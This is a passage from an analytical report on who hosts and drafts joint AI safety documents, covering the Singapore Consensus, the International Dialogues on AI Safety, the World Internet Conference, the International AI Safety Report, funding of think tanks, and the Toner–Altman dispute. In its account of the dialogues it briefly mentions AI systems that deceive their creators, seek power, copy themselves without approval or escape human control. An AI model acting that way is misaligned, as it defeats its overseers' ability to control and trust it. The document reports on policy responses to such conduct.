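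The report finds that new data may not settle the dispute in time. Toner and colleagues add that each side can explain away awkward results. When an AI model fails at something simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a basic limit and the other blames poor software around the model. When AI masters new tasks, one side expects the rest to follow, and the other says the easy tasks came first.

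As a result, the two papers make different kinds of recommendations. Clymer and colleagues tell developers what they "should" do. Toner and colleagues offer policymakers options, mostly on disclosure, because the participants could agree that they lacked information. The papers come closest on disclosure to governments. Clymer and colleagues want developers to report serious new risks quickly. CSET's participants generally favoured more openness but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that a legal duty could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say.

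The intended readers differ as well. Clymer and colleagues write of developers' "home governments", a phrase that fits any country. CSET's options for Washington include restricting access to computing power to slow competitors and using intelligence agencies to learn about AI research inside foreign companies. Six of the Safe AI Forum paper's authors work at Chinese organisations and could hardly have signed a paper listing those options.

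For a forecast, CSET's choice looks better, since a consensus estimate would have hidden why its guests disagreed, which was the most useful thing they knew. For a set of safeguards, the Safe AI Forum's choice gives developers something specific to do. Neither choice stops participants from going further elsewhere. Saif Khan, who co-organised CSET's workshop, works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that later published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* The paper calls the term "pacing" vague and cautions against any hasty decision to slow AI down. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the dispute in part of a sentence, which Clark reprinted, saying it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

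### How much was the host's doing?

The two workshops differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that the hosts caused the different results. They had different guests, who might have agreed or disagreed in the same way under any host. CSET's report came out nine months after the Safe AI Forum's paper, in a fast-moving field, and its authors had read that paper. Neither host has published a transcript, an early draft or a list of rejected proposals. Hosts and guests also choose each other. A host known for work on catastrophic risk will attract people who already worry about it, so guests may have arrived with some of the views that the host seems to have given them.

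CSET's workshop came closer to an experiment because it produced two texts. The other is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini drafted. At the workshop, Carlini kept asking the others for the first event on which their predictions would differ, and they could not find one that would happen in the next few years. The essay lists eleven points on which the two camps agree, including that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that the law should require developers to be open about their safety measures, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous.

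The same discussion led to a report about disagreement and an essay about agreement, and the two are consistent. Toner told the podcast that the near-term agreement was "kind of a bummer" because it meant that early evidence would not show who was right. Carlini and his co-authors presented it as common ground. The choice of question and drafter evidently made a large difference to what readers learned, even though some of the same people worked on both.

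The essay also suggests what might have happened if the Safe AI Forum had invited Kapoor. He and his co-author Arvind Narayanan agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that companies should quickly share information about safety incidents with outsiders. Someone with those views could probably have accepted much of what Clymer and colleagues recommend, while still doubting that AI will ever cross their second threshold. If so, the way the forum worded its question did more to produce agreement than leaving people out did.

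The experiment has flaws. Carlini also drew on conversations at the Curve, a conference, and elsewhere, and only three of the people behind the essay had been at CSET's workshop. Carlini was not a host, so the essay is better evidence for the influence of the question and the writer than for the influence of the host. A proper test would divide one guest list at random between two hosts, give both the same subject, and compare the papers. No host seems to have tried this, and few busy researchers would volunteer for it.

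## How do hosts get American and Chinese researchers into one document?

The Safe AI Forum's paper on automated AI research had Chinese co-authors but nobody from an American frontier lab. Few hosts can get both groups into one document.

### A host for two governments

Researchers at rival American labs mainly need their employers' permission to write together. If a co-author works for Huawei, which has been under American trade restrictions since 2019, an American employer also has to consider how the US government might react. Chinese employers presumably have similar worries about their own government. A careful host can reassure both companies' lawyers, but a host close to one government will struggle to reassure the other.

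The two governments kept their distance for much of 2026. At that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, China promoted a new global AI cooperation organisation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted that none of its 29 founding signatories was a major Western democracy. The United States took part in the United Nations' AI dialogue in Geneva only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). By then, scientists from both countries had been signing joint texts for almost three years.

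Hosts did this through four main projects, each dividing up the work differently. Singapore's government, a group of senior scientists and a conference organisation based in Beijing ran one each, and the fourth was an expert report commissioned by governments.

### Singapore's research agenda

Singapore has close ties with both countries and no frontier lab. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planning committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft for the first edition before the meeting. Three of them worked at American universities, two at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the American labs had influenced the draft before any of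 their staff arrived.

All the participants received the draft, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025. The writers then revised it through several rounds of written and in-person comments. Two of the five writing coordinators were officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, so the host government helped produce the text as well as paying for the venue.

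It is unclear how the writers settled objections. They aimed for "points of broad consensus" but did not define "broad" and recorded no votes or dissents. They avoided some arguments by leaving out AI policy. They defined contested terms such as "artificial general intelligence" for that document only, and made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than anyone else's.

They divided technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers ways to monitor a working system and intervene if something goes wrong.

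The writers also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing. Their first example is thresholds for unacceptable risk. A lab reveals little by explaining how it would recognise a dangerous model, and it benefits if its rivals can recognise one too. The same reasoning applies between countries, so the subject suits a host that needs to keep everyone taking part.

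The 2025 contributors included eleven people from six American companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, and none worked for a Chinese company that builds large models.

### What changed in 2026

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, brought together people from 13 countries. All eight members of the first committee joined a new steering committee of fourteen. The newcomers included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an official of the Singaporean agency, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. The number of members at Chinese organisations rose from two to five.

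*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the 2025 text. Its three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The writers sent the update to the steering committee and the participants for comment. Two of the seven writing coordinators in 2026 worked for Chinese organisations, including one of the lead writers, up from none in 2025.

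Four Chinese companies took part for the first time, with one contributor each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The American contingent shrank to six people at five companies because xAI was no longer represented. Dan Hendrycks, listed under xAI in 2025, was now listed under the Center for AI Safety. Several important Chinese developers were still missing, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Neither list includes a US federal employee, although both include officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

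The writers added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of "control" in 2025. It covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as patching vulnerable software quickly and sharing incident reports. They made the change because misuse had grown sharply during the year. They also warned that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years", which is stronger language than a consensus document usually contains.

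A companion report covers AI agents, systems that can act on their own. Its ten principles include "least privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility", making sure people can stop it. For each principle, the report describes the rules in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and then the practices companies already use. This method suits a mixed group because participants can agree that a practice exists and works without agreeing on whether any government should require it.

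### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' own website. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine Noema, compares the meetings with the Pugwash Conferences, which it credits with helping to bring about several nuclear arms treaties. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the third dialogue, so the comparison is not fully independent.

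The meetings are small and closed, and last two to four days. Participants agree on a short statement, which the organisers publish in English and Chinese with the signatories' names. The scientists have often then taken the statement straight to officials. In Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

Each later statement was more specific than the first. At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, the participants asked in general terms for coordinated action on research and governance. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants set red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

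At the third meeting, in Venice that September, participants discussed how to enforce those red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Its signatories wanted international agreements for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways to verify what developers and states claim.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The signatories called for compulsory safety testing and red lines that an international body could help verify. Others in China had similar concerns at the time. At the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai that month, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

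The fifth meeting, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, focused on human misuse of AI. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with minimal resources could carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) states that the participants drafted and signed the text over the three days. But the text contains twelve priorities on cyberattacks and biological weapons, many with several parts, so someone probably brought a draft.

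Only a few lab employees sign. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Nobody at the first meeting gave an AI developer as an employer. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice alongside Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and in Shanghai alongside Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Bowman, who also gives a university post, is the only employee of an American frontier lab on any of the four lists. None of the signatories gives OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer.

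The Chinese signatories are also more senior within their companies. Three are founders, chief executives or chief scientists, while Bowman is a "member of technical staff". This may be because the founding scientists know some companies better than others. Tang, for example, is a professor at Tsinghua. American companies may also see more legal and political risk in signing a statement that calls for binding rules than in contributing to a list of research topics, as eleven of their people did in 2025.

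As in Oxford in 2017, attendees and signatories can differ. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, as a prominent attendee, but he did not sign, although two of his researchers did. He may have disagreed with the text, or his position may have made signing inappropriate. The organisers publish no full attendance lists, so other attendees who did not sign are harder to identify.

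### The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual Chinese government event in Wuzhen and is now an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead its programme on AI safety and governance. Zeng also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, and both have signed statements at the International Dialogues. The programme published its report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, in November 2025 (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025).

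Experts from more than 40 organisations contributed. Most of the organisations were Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the model developer MiniMax, telecoms companies and state media. The other contributors included academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Nobody from an American frontier lab took part. All fourteen members of the writing group came from Chinese institutions or the conference itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the programme but was not in the writing group.

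The report proposes a global system for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre. A new platform, mandated by the General Assembly, would coordinate standards, share warnings about risks and eventually oversee states' commitments. Experts would handle routine risks, and heads of government would handle the most serious ones. Rich countries with advanced AI would have heavier duties than developing countries, an idea taken from climate treaties.

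Western scholars of international governance would find much of this acceptable, but an American company's lawyers would reject other passages. The writers criticise export controls and "technological blockades", and suggest that these may harm the countries that impose them. They recommend sharing computing power, algorithms and data across borders, and describe the goal as "a community with a shared future for humankind", a standard phrase of Chinese foreign policy. The co-leadership attracted foreign academics but did not make the text neutral between the two governments.

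### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of its advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China nominated a member, but the United States did not. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary by Equitable Futures, describes this as Washington's refusal to back the report.

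The project keeps the labs out of the drafting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people, none of whom lists a frontier lab as an employer. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the governments' panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Eighteen companies reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was Chinese, but Chinese experts had other roles. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

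The writers consider comments and use them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility, so a company can correct an error or press for a softer sentence but cannot block a finding. A company also risks little by taking part, because the acknowledgements name the companies that reviewed the draft but not the employees who wrote the comments. A separate list names informal reviewers without their employers. It includes Micah Carroll, presumably the OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

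Readers cannot see what the companies asked for or which requests succeeded. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model for much of this work, publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Its member governments also approve the summary line by line, which is slow and gives each of them a chance to weaken it. Bengio's writers avoided that danger, but the governments are less committed to the report and do not necessarily share its views.

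The writers also avoided many arguments by making no policy recommendations. This left the next step to policymakers, as Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch.

### Who holds the pen

| | Singapore, 2026 | International Dialogues | World Internet Conference, 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Lead writers from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI | Participants, in a few days | Fourteen people from Chinese institutions or the conference | Over 30 experts under Bengio |
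| American frontier labs | Five, as contributors | Anthropic only, through one signatory | None | Five, as reviewers |
| Chinese AI companies | Four, as contributors | Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, through signatories | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and others, as contributors | None |
| Someone who objects can | Comment in several rounds | Argue in the room, or not sign | Comment to the writers | Comment to the writers, who decide |
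| Result | Research priorities, and principles for agents | Short list of demands | Plan for a UN system | Evidence without recommendations |

Signing gives participants the most power over a text, because the organisers want their signature and they can withhold it. That makes agreement harder to reach, which may be why the dialogues invite about 30 people rather than 100. Reviewing gives the least power, so it is easiest for a company to accept. Singapore's contributors have a level of power in between. The note on the 2026 list separates their views from those of their employers, but leaves open whether each contributor agrees with the text.

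The four projects also depend on many of the same people. All four founders of the International Dialogues sit on Singapore's 2026 steering committee, and three of them, Russell, Yao and Zhang, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. This overlap means the projects can build on one another quickly, and the Singapore agenda takes its structure from Bengio's report. But the overlap also makes agreement between the documents weak evidence that a wider group of scientists agrees.

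### Does a wider group write vaguer texts?

A text seems likely to get vaguer as more countries and companies have to accept it. One way to test this is to compare what the four documents recommend about dangerous models. Tsinghua University's Chinese announcement, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), includes the full London statement, along with the English version.

| Text | Recommendation | Who should act | When | With what force |
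|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2026 | Develop tougher tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Researchers and their funders | Now | None |
| International Dialogues, London, 2026 | Test models before release, and delay release where necessary | Governments and developers | When a model passes a threshold for cyber capability | "A legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" |
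| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Agree on rapid protocols for suspending risky experiments, halting deployment and freezing financial flows | Several countries together | In extreme emergencies | Not specified |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | None | | | |

The table appears to support the suggestion. The dialogues, with the smallest group, produced the most complete recommendation, which included actors, a trigger, a consequence and a legal form. But the signatories did not say where the threshold should lie, and a company's release date would depend on that. The Safe AI Forum's much smaller workshop did set numerical thresholds. The two projects with over 100 contributors asked for more research or recommended nothing.

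The larger projects did not set out to recommend laws. Singapore's writers excluded policy from the start, and Bengio's team chose to inform policymakers without advising them. A small group with the same instructions would also have recommended no laws.

Comparing editions of the same project removes some of that difficulty, and it suggests that a wider group does not have to write in generalities. Singapore's participants came from more countries in 2026 than in 2025 and included Chinese companies for the first time, yet the text became more specific. The 2025 text suggested developing "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as a research topic. The 2026 text listed priorities by type of harm, such as filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, and added the ten principles for agents. The International Dialogues had about 20 signatories in 2023 and 32 in Shanghai two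 years later, and the later statement was much more detailed. Both groups had gained experience by then, and real incidents had given them something definite to write about.

Wider participation seems to limit which subjects a document covers more than how precise it is. Singapore kept the American and Chinese companies together by discussing research and leaving out policy, including export controls. The London signatories wrote about criminals and terrorists, whom both governments fear, and not about what the two states might do to each other with AI. The World Internet Conference's writers addressed export controls and access to computing power, and no American lab took part. After the 2026 Shanghai conference, Asia Society judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support but that joint action against misuse might. So agreement on misuse may hide disagreement on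 other subjects.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, show the limits of this approach. Alibaba, one of the main publishers of such models, had a contributor in Singapore. The 2026 text accepts that developers cannot recall a model after release and that the model's safeguards are fairly easy to remove. It recommends testing, before release, how much harm someone could do by retraining the model, but it does not say what a developer should do if the results are bad. The London signatories also recognized that release is irreversible, and concluded that governments and developers should be able to delay it.

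## How neutral are the hosts?

A host that builds no AI models can still depend on the companies that do. It may take their money, exchange staff with them, or campaign for policies that suit some of them better than others. Hosts of AI safety workshops have done all of these, to very different degrees.

### Who pays

GovAI has the strictest published rule on funding. It states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations" and will refuse any gift that might compromise its independence or accuracy. The word "currently" leaves it free to change the rule. Its funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that year), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, and individuals who gave through two donation websites.

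CSET takes money from technology companies, and its *Funding Policy* lists donors in bands by size of gift. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, gave between $200,000 and $500,000. Apple, Google Research, Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to the labs, each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

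These sums are small beside the more than $100 million that CSET reported in total funds for 2019 to 2025. Based on their donation bands, the seven donors linked to technology companies together gave between about $1.3 million and $11.3 million, or roughly 1% to 11% of the total. This estimate excludes the Musk Foundation and assumes that the donor list covers roughly the same years. Nearly all the rest came from Open Philanthropy, which launched the centre with $55 million and later added $42 million.

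CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists only two donors of $1 million or more that year, Google.org and Craig Falls, a private individual. Open Philanthropy is not on the 2025 list under either of its names, perhaps because its large grants date from earlier years. Unless CSET receives a similar grant to replace them, Google's money will matter more to it than it has so far. CSET nevertheless spent part of 2025 on a workshop whose report offered policymakers ways to make companies such as Google disclose more about their research.

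CSET's conflict rules deal with its staff more than its donors. Employees must tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in a register, which it reviews regularly and whenever a new project begins. It may then add a disclosure to a report or take the person off the project. Outsiders cannot see the register, so they can check CSET's donors but not its staff's interests.

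OpenAI's nonprofit arm gave the Center for AI Safety $333,333 for "research to ensure AI safety". This was about 2.6% of the $13 million in grants to the centre in 2023 and 2024 recorded in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a database entry drawn from American tax filings. Georgetown University, which houses CSET, passed on another $360,869, though the entry does not show which part of the university did so.

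Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was by far the largest donor, giving $9.2 million. It has long paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. One grant of $4,025,729 appears under Good Ventures in the tax filings and under Open Philanthropy in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

| Host | Largest funder on record | Money linked to AI companies |
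|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | No company donations |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy, $97 million in two grants | Google.org, Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI, the Frontier Model Forum's fund and others |
| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures, $9.2 million of the $13 million recorded for 2023 and 2024 | $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit |

The Oxford and Cambridge centres behind the 2017 workshop relied on funding from foundations and wealthy technologists. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million to create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and helped fund it. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, the year he co-founded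 OpenAI, and the institute passed $1.5 million of it to Oxford for a project on AI policy. The institute also part-funded the 2018 report, but that link is much too weak to explain why OpenAI's staff signed it.

### One funder behind several hosts

Open Philanthropy funded many of these organisations with particular aims in mind. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes GovAI as part of an effort to build a field of capable people who want "transformative AI" to bring lasting, widely shared benefits. Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to give better advice on matters such as technological competition between great powers.

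Open Philanthropy has had ties to the labs since at least 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million and its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and he has since gone to work there. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET, and she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it.

The investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, also in 2021, overlap heavily with the hosts' donors. Tallinn, who led the round, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports GovAI. Moskovitz also invested. So did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit that has been one of GovAI's main institutional funders, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who gave CSET between $100,000 and $1 million in 2025. GovAI's rule against company donations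 does not cover donations from a company's shareholders.

A rival of Anthropic could fairly ask whether hosts with these backers would treat it even-handedly. The papers give that suspicion little support. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper led from GovAI, had lead authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from Anthropic. In 2025, GovAI's researchers criticised company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model, a criticism that is awkward for every lab. Several of the backers invested in Anthropic for the same reason they support the hosts, which is that they worry about dangerous AI.

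That shared worry is the more serious problem. A host can be fair between OpenAI and Anthropic and still assume, as most leaders of both companies do, that AI may soon transform the world and could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who expect AI to be an ordinary technology, or who care mainly about the harms it does now, are less likely to run an organisation that Open Philanthropy wants to fund. This can affect what the papers contain even if no funder edits them.

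The hosts' defenders answer that somebody had to pay. When CSET opened in 2019, few other donors cared about the security implications of AI, and without philanthropy the hosts would have needed more money from the companies. CSET also invited a prominent sceptic, Sayash Kapoor, to its 2025 workshop and gave his view as much room as the opposite one. So the money does not decide everything, and it probably influences which hosts exist more than what a given host writes.

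Depending on one funder is also risky for the hosts. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of $1.87 million to the Center for AI Safety, an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. Coefficient Giving has itself become less dependent on a single donor. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before.

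### People on both sides

GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, left to become DeepMind's head of long-term AI strategy and governance, and for a time he also chaired GovAI's board of advisers. GovAI said it was aware that such dual roles needed care. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest had to stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong one also had to avoid giving an opinion that might bias it. Such rules are hard to apply to a chairman's influence on an organisation's general direction, which is hard to divide into separate decisions.

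Dafoe was not on GovAI's board by the time of its 2025 report. Two of the board's five members, Toner and Tasha McCauley, are former OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. In a 2024 article for *The Economist*, they argued that no AI company can be trusted to regulate itself. They too have ties to a lab, but their vote and article give little sign that they want to please OpenAI.

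Junior staff move in larger numbers. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 for its three-month fellowships, and people from that year's programmes went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum. Others went to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and the Safe AI Forum, which is also a host. GovAI trains young researchers who hope for a job at a lab, which gives them some reason not to offend one, but it also trains researchers who hope to work for a regulator and have a different incentive.

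GovAI also advises frontier labs on their safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company will not accept. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the same companies. This work makes GovAI's staff unusually well informed, which is why both the labs and the EU want their help. But it also means that they help write the rules, help companies meet them, and publish assessments of how well the companies do.

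Former lab employees who join a host may still be bound by agreements with the lab. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Jacob Hilton said he had signed such an agreement, which also barred him from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, gave up his shares to avoid being bound. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). While such agreements were in force, a host that recruited from OpenAI could unknowingly have employed people who were not free to criticise the company.

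### The dispute over a CSET paper

In October 2023, while Toner held posts at CSET and on OpenAI's board, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she co-wrote, on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper recommends "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it goes back on them. A company loses little by breaking a vague promise to be careful, but it loses more by breaking a specific public commitment or by not using test facilities it has already spent heavily on.

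Most of the paper was about governments, but one of its three case studies covered companies that release language models. The authors wrote that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" in the industry. They praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. This restraint was a costly signal because Anthropic gave up an early lead.

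According to Futurism's summary of an email seen by *The New York Times*, Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He also wrote that any criticism from a director carries weight. Toner reportedly told the board that she wished she had phrased some things better and that she had been writing for an academic audience.

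Accounts differ about what Altman did next. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a report in *The New Yorker*, based on an unnamed source, that he set directors against one another to force Toner out. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had lied to other directors to force her out. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman denied misleading anyone in the company when a lawyer for Musk cross-examined him in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

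The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The paper was only one cause of his dismissal. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him when the paper came out, and their main complaint was that he had withheld information from them for years.

Both sides had a case on the narrower question of whether she should have written it. A director who compares her company unfavourably with a competitor during a federal investigation can do it real damage. But OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. A think tank also cannot let its researchers soften findings to protect a company they oversee. She could have left the company case study to her co-authors, and CSET's current rules mention recusal as a remedy.

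The dispute also shows a weakness in the hosts' independence that outsiders would not normally see. Readers learned of the conflict only because the paper criticised Toner's company, OpenAI. If she had left out the comparison to spare the company, nobody outside would have suspected anything.

Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time, defended the work in an interview with Axios (2023). He said that CSET's staff "don't have an ideology when we start a piece" and that the paper was mainly about governments. The paper gave examples of company signals that had worked and others where "the jury is still out". He saw no reason for CSET to reduce its contact with Silicon Valley. He was also concerned that people who wanted to maximise profit from AI now seemed to have the advantage. Many would agree with him, but this was an opinion about an industry that CSET studies and invites to meetings.

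OpenAI and CSET had been on good terms shortly before. Two CSET researchers, Margarita Konaev and Andrew Lohn, co-wrote the proceedings that OpenAI published in August 2023 from its own workshop. Toner became CSET's interim head in September 2025, two months after the centre's workshop on automated AI research. The workshop's report names guests with links to Microsoft, Anthropic and probably Google DeepMind, but nobody with a known link to OpenAI. The company may have stayed away because of Toner, but the report omits so many names and employers that OpenAI staff could easily have attended.

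### Hosts with opinions of their own

CSET says that it does not lobby and provides "data and analysis" to policymakers, though its publications may include researchers' views on what would promote security. It is fairly neutral between American companies but does not try to be neutral between countries. In 2025 it held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. It also invited the chairman of the House committee on China to give the keynote at a conference on Chinese AI. A Chinese lab would have good reason to decline an invitation from CSET.

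GovAI's researchers also take positions on policy. In 2025 they proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain and argued for official supervision of frontier developers. They publish these proposals as their own analyses, and labs that disagree can still send staff to GovAI seminars.

The Center for AI Safety is less neutral because it campaigns. Open Philanthropy describes the Center's work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". The Center's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies for legislation and in 2024 co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments, but the governor vetoed it.

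A lab might worry that such an organisation would use the names of the lab's staff to support a law the lab opposes. Few labs have faced this, because the centre hardly ever gets rival labs to write together. Its best-known joint text is the one-sentence statement of 2023, which proposes no law. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, and their companies still opposed the centre's bill a year later.

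The centre's research papers do not fit the workshop pattern either. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, but that cross-lab paper came out before the centre existed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard test questions that the centre compiled with Scale AI, has hundreds of authors, who qualified by submitting questions in response to an open call. The centre has held at least one workshop, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, on making models resist deliberate attempts to fool them. But no known paper by staff of rival frontier labs came out of a workshop at the centre.

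Hendrycks has also advised xAI for a token salary, and Musk, who owned xAI, was the most prominent head of an AI company to support SB 1047. The two men may have reached the same view independently, since both had been warning about AI for years, but a competitor would notice the connection.

The centre's defence is that its opinions are public, so anyone who accepts an invitation knows what it wants. The assumptions of a host that claims to have no ideology are harder to find. This is a good argument for attending with the centre's opinions in mind, but it is less reassuring to someone who later reads a joint paper without knowing who organised it.

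### A workshop that OpenAI co-hosted

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* is the clearest case of a lab co-hosting. OpenAI ran the workshop with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and published the proceedings on its website in August 2023. Of the 23 authors, five worked for OpenAI and seven for the Berkeley lab or its university, so more than half came from the two hosts. The others included two people from Anthropic, two from Hugging Face, one from Microsoft and several from think tanks.

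Shoker and colleagues state who did what. The first author, Sarah Shoker of OpenAI, is credited with writing, research, organising the workshop and setting the paper's direction. The second, Andrew Reddie of Berkeley, has the same credits except for writing. At least in the formal record, OpenAI had the larger part in the drafting.

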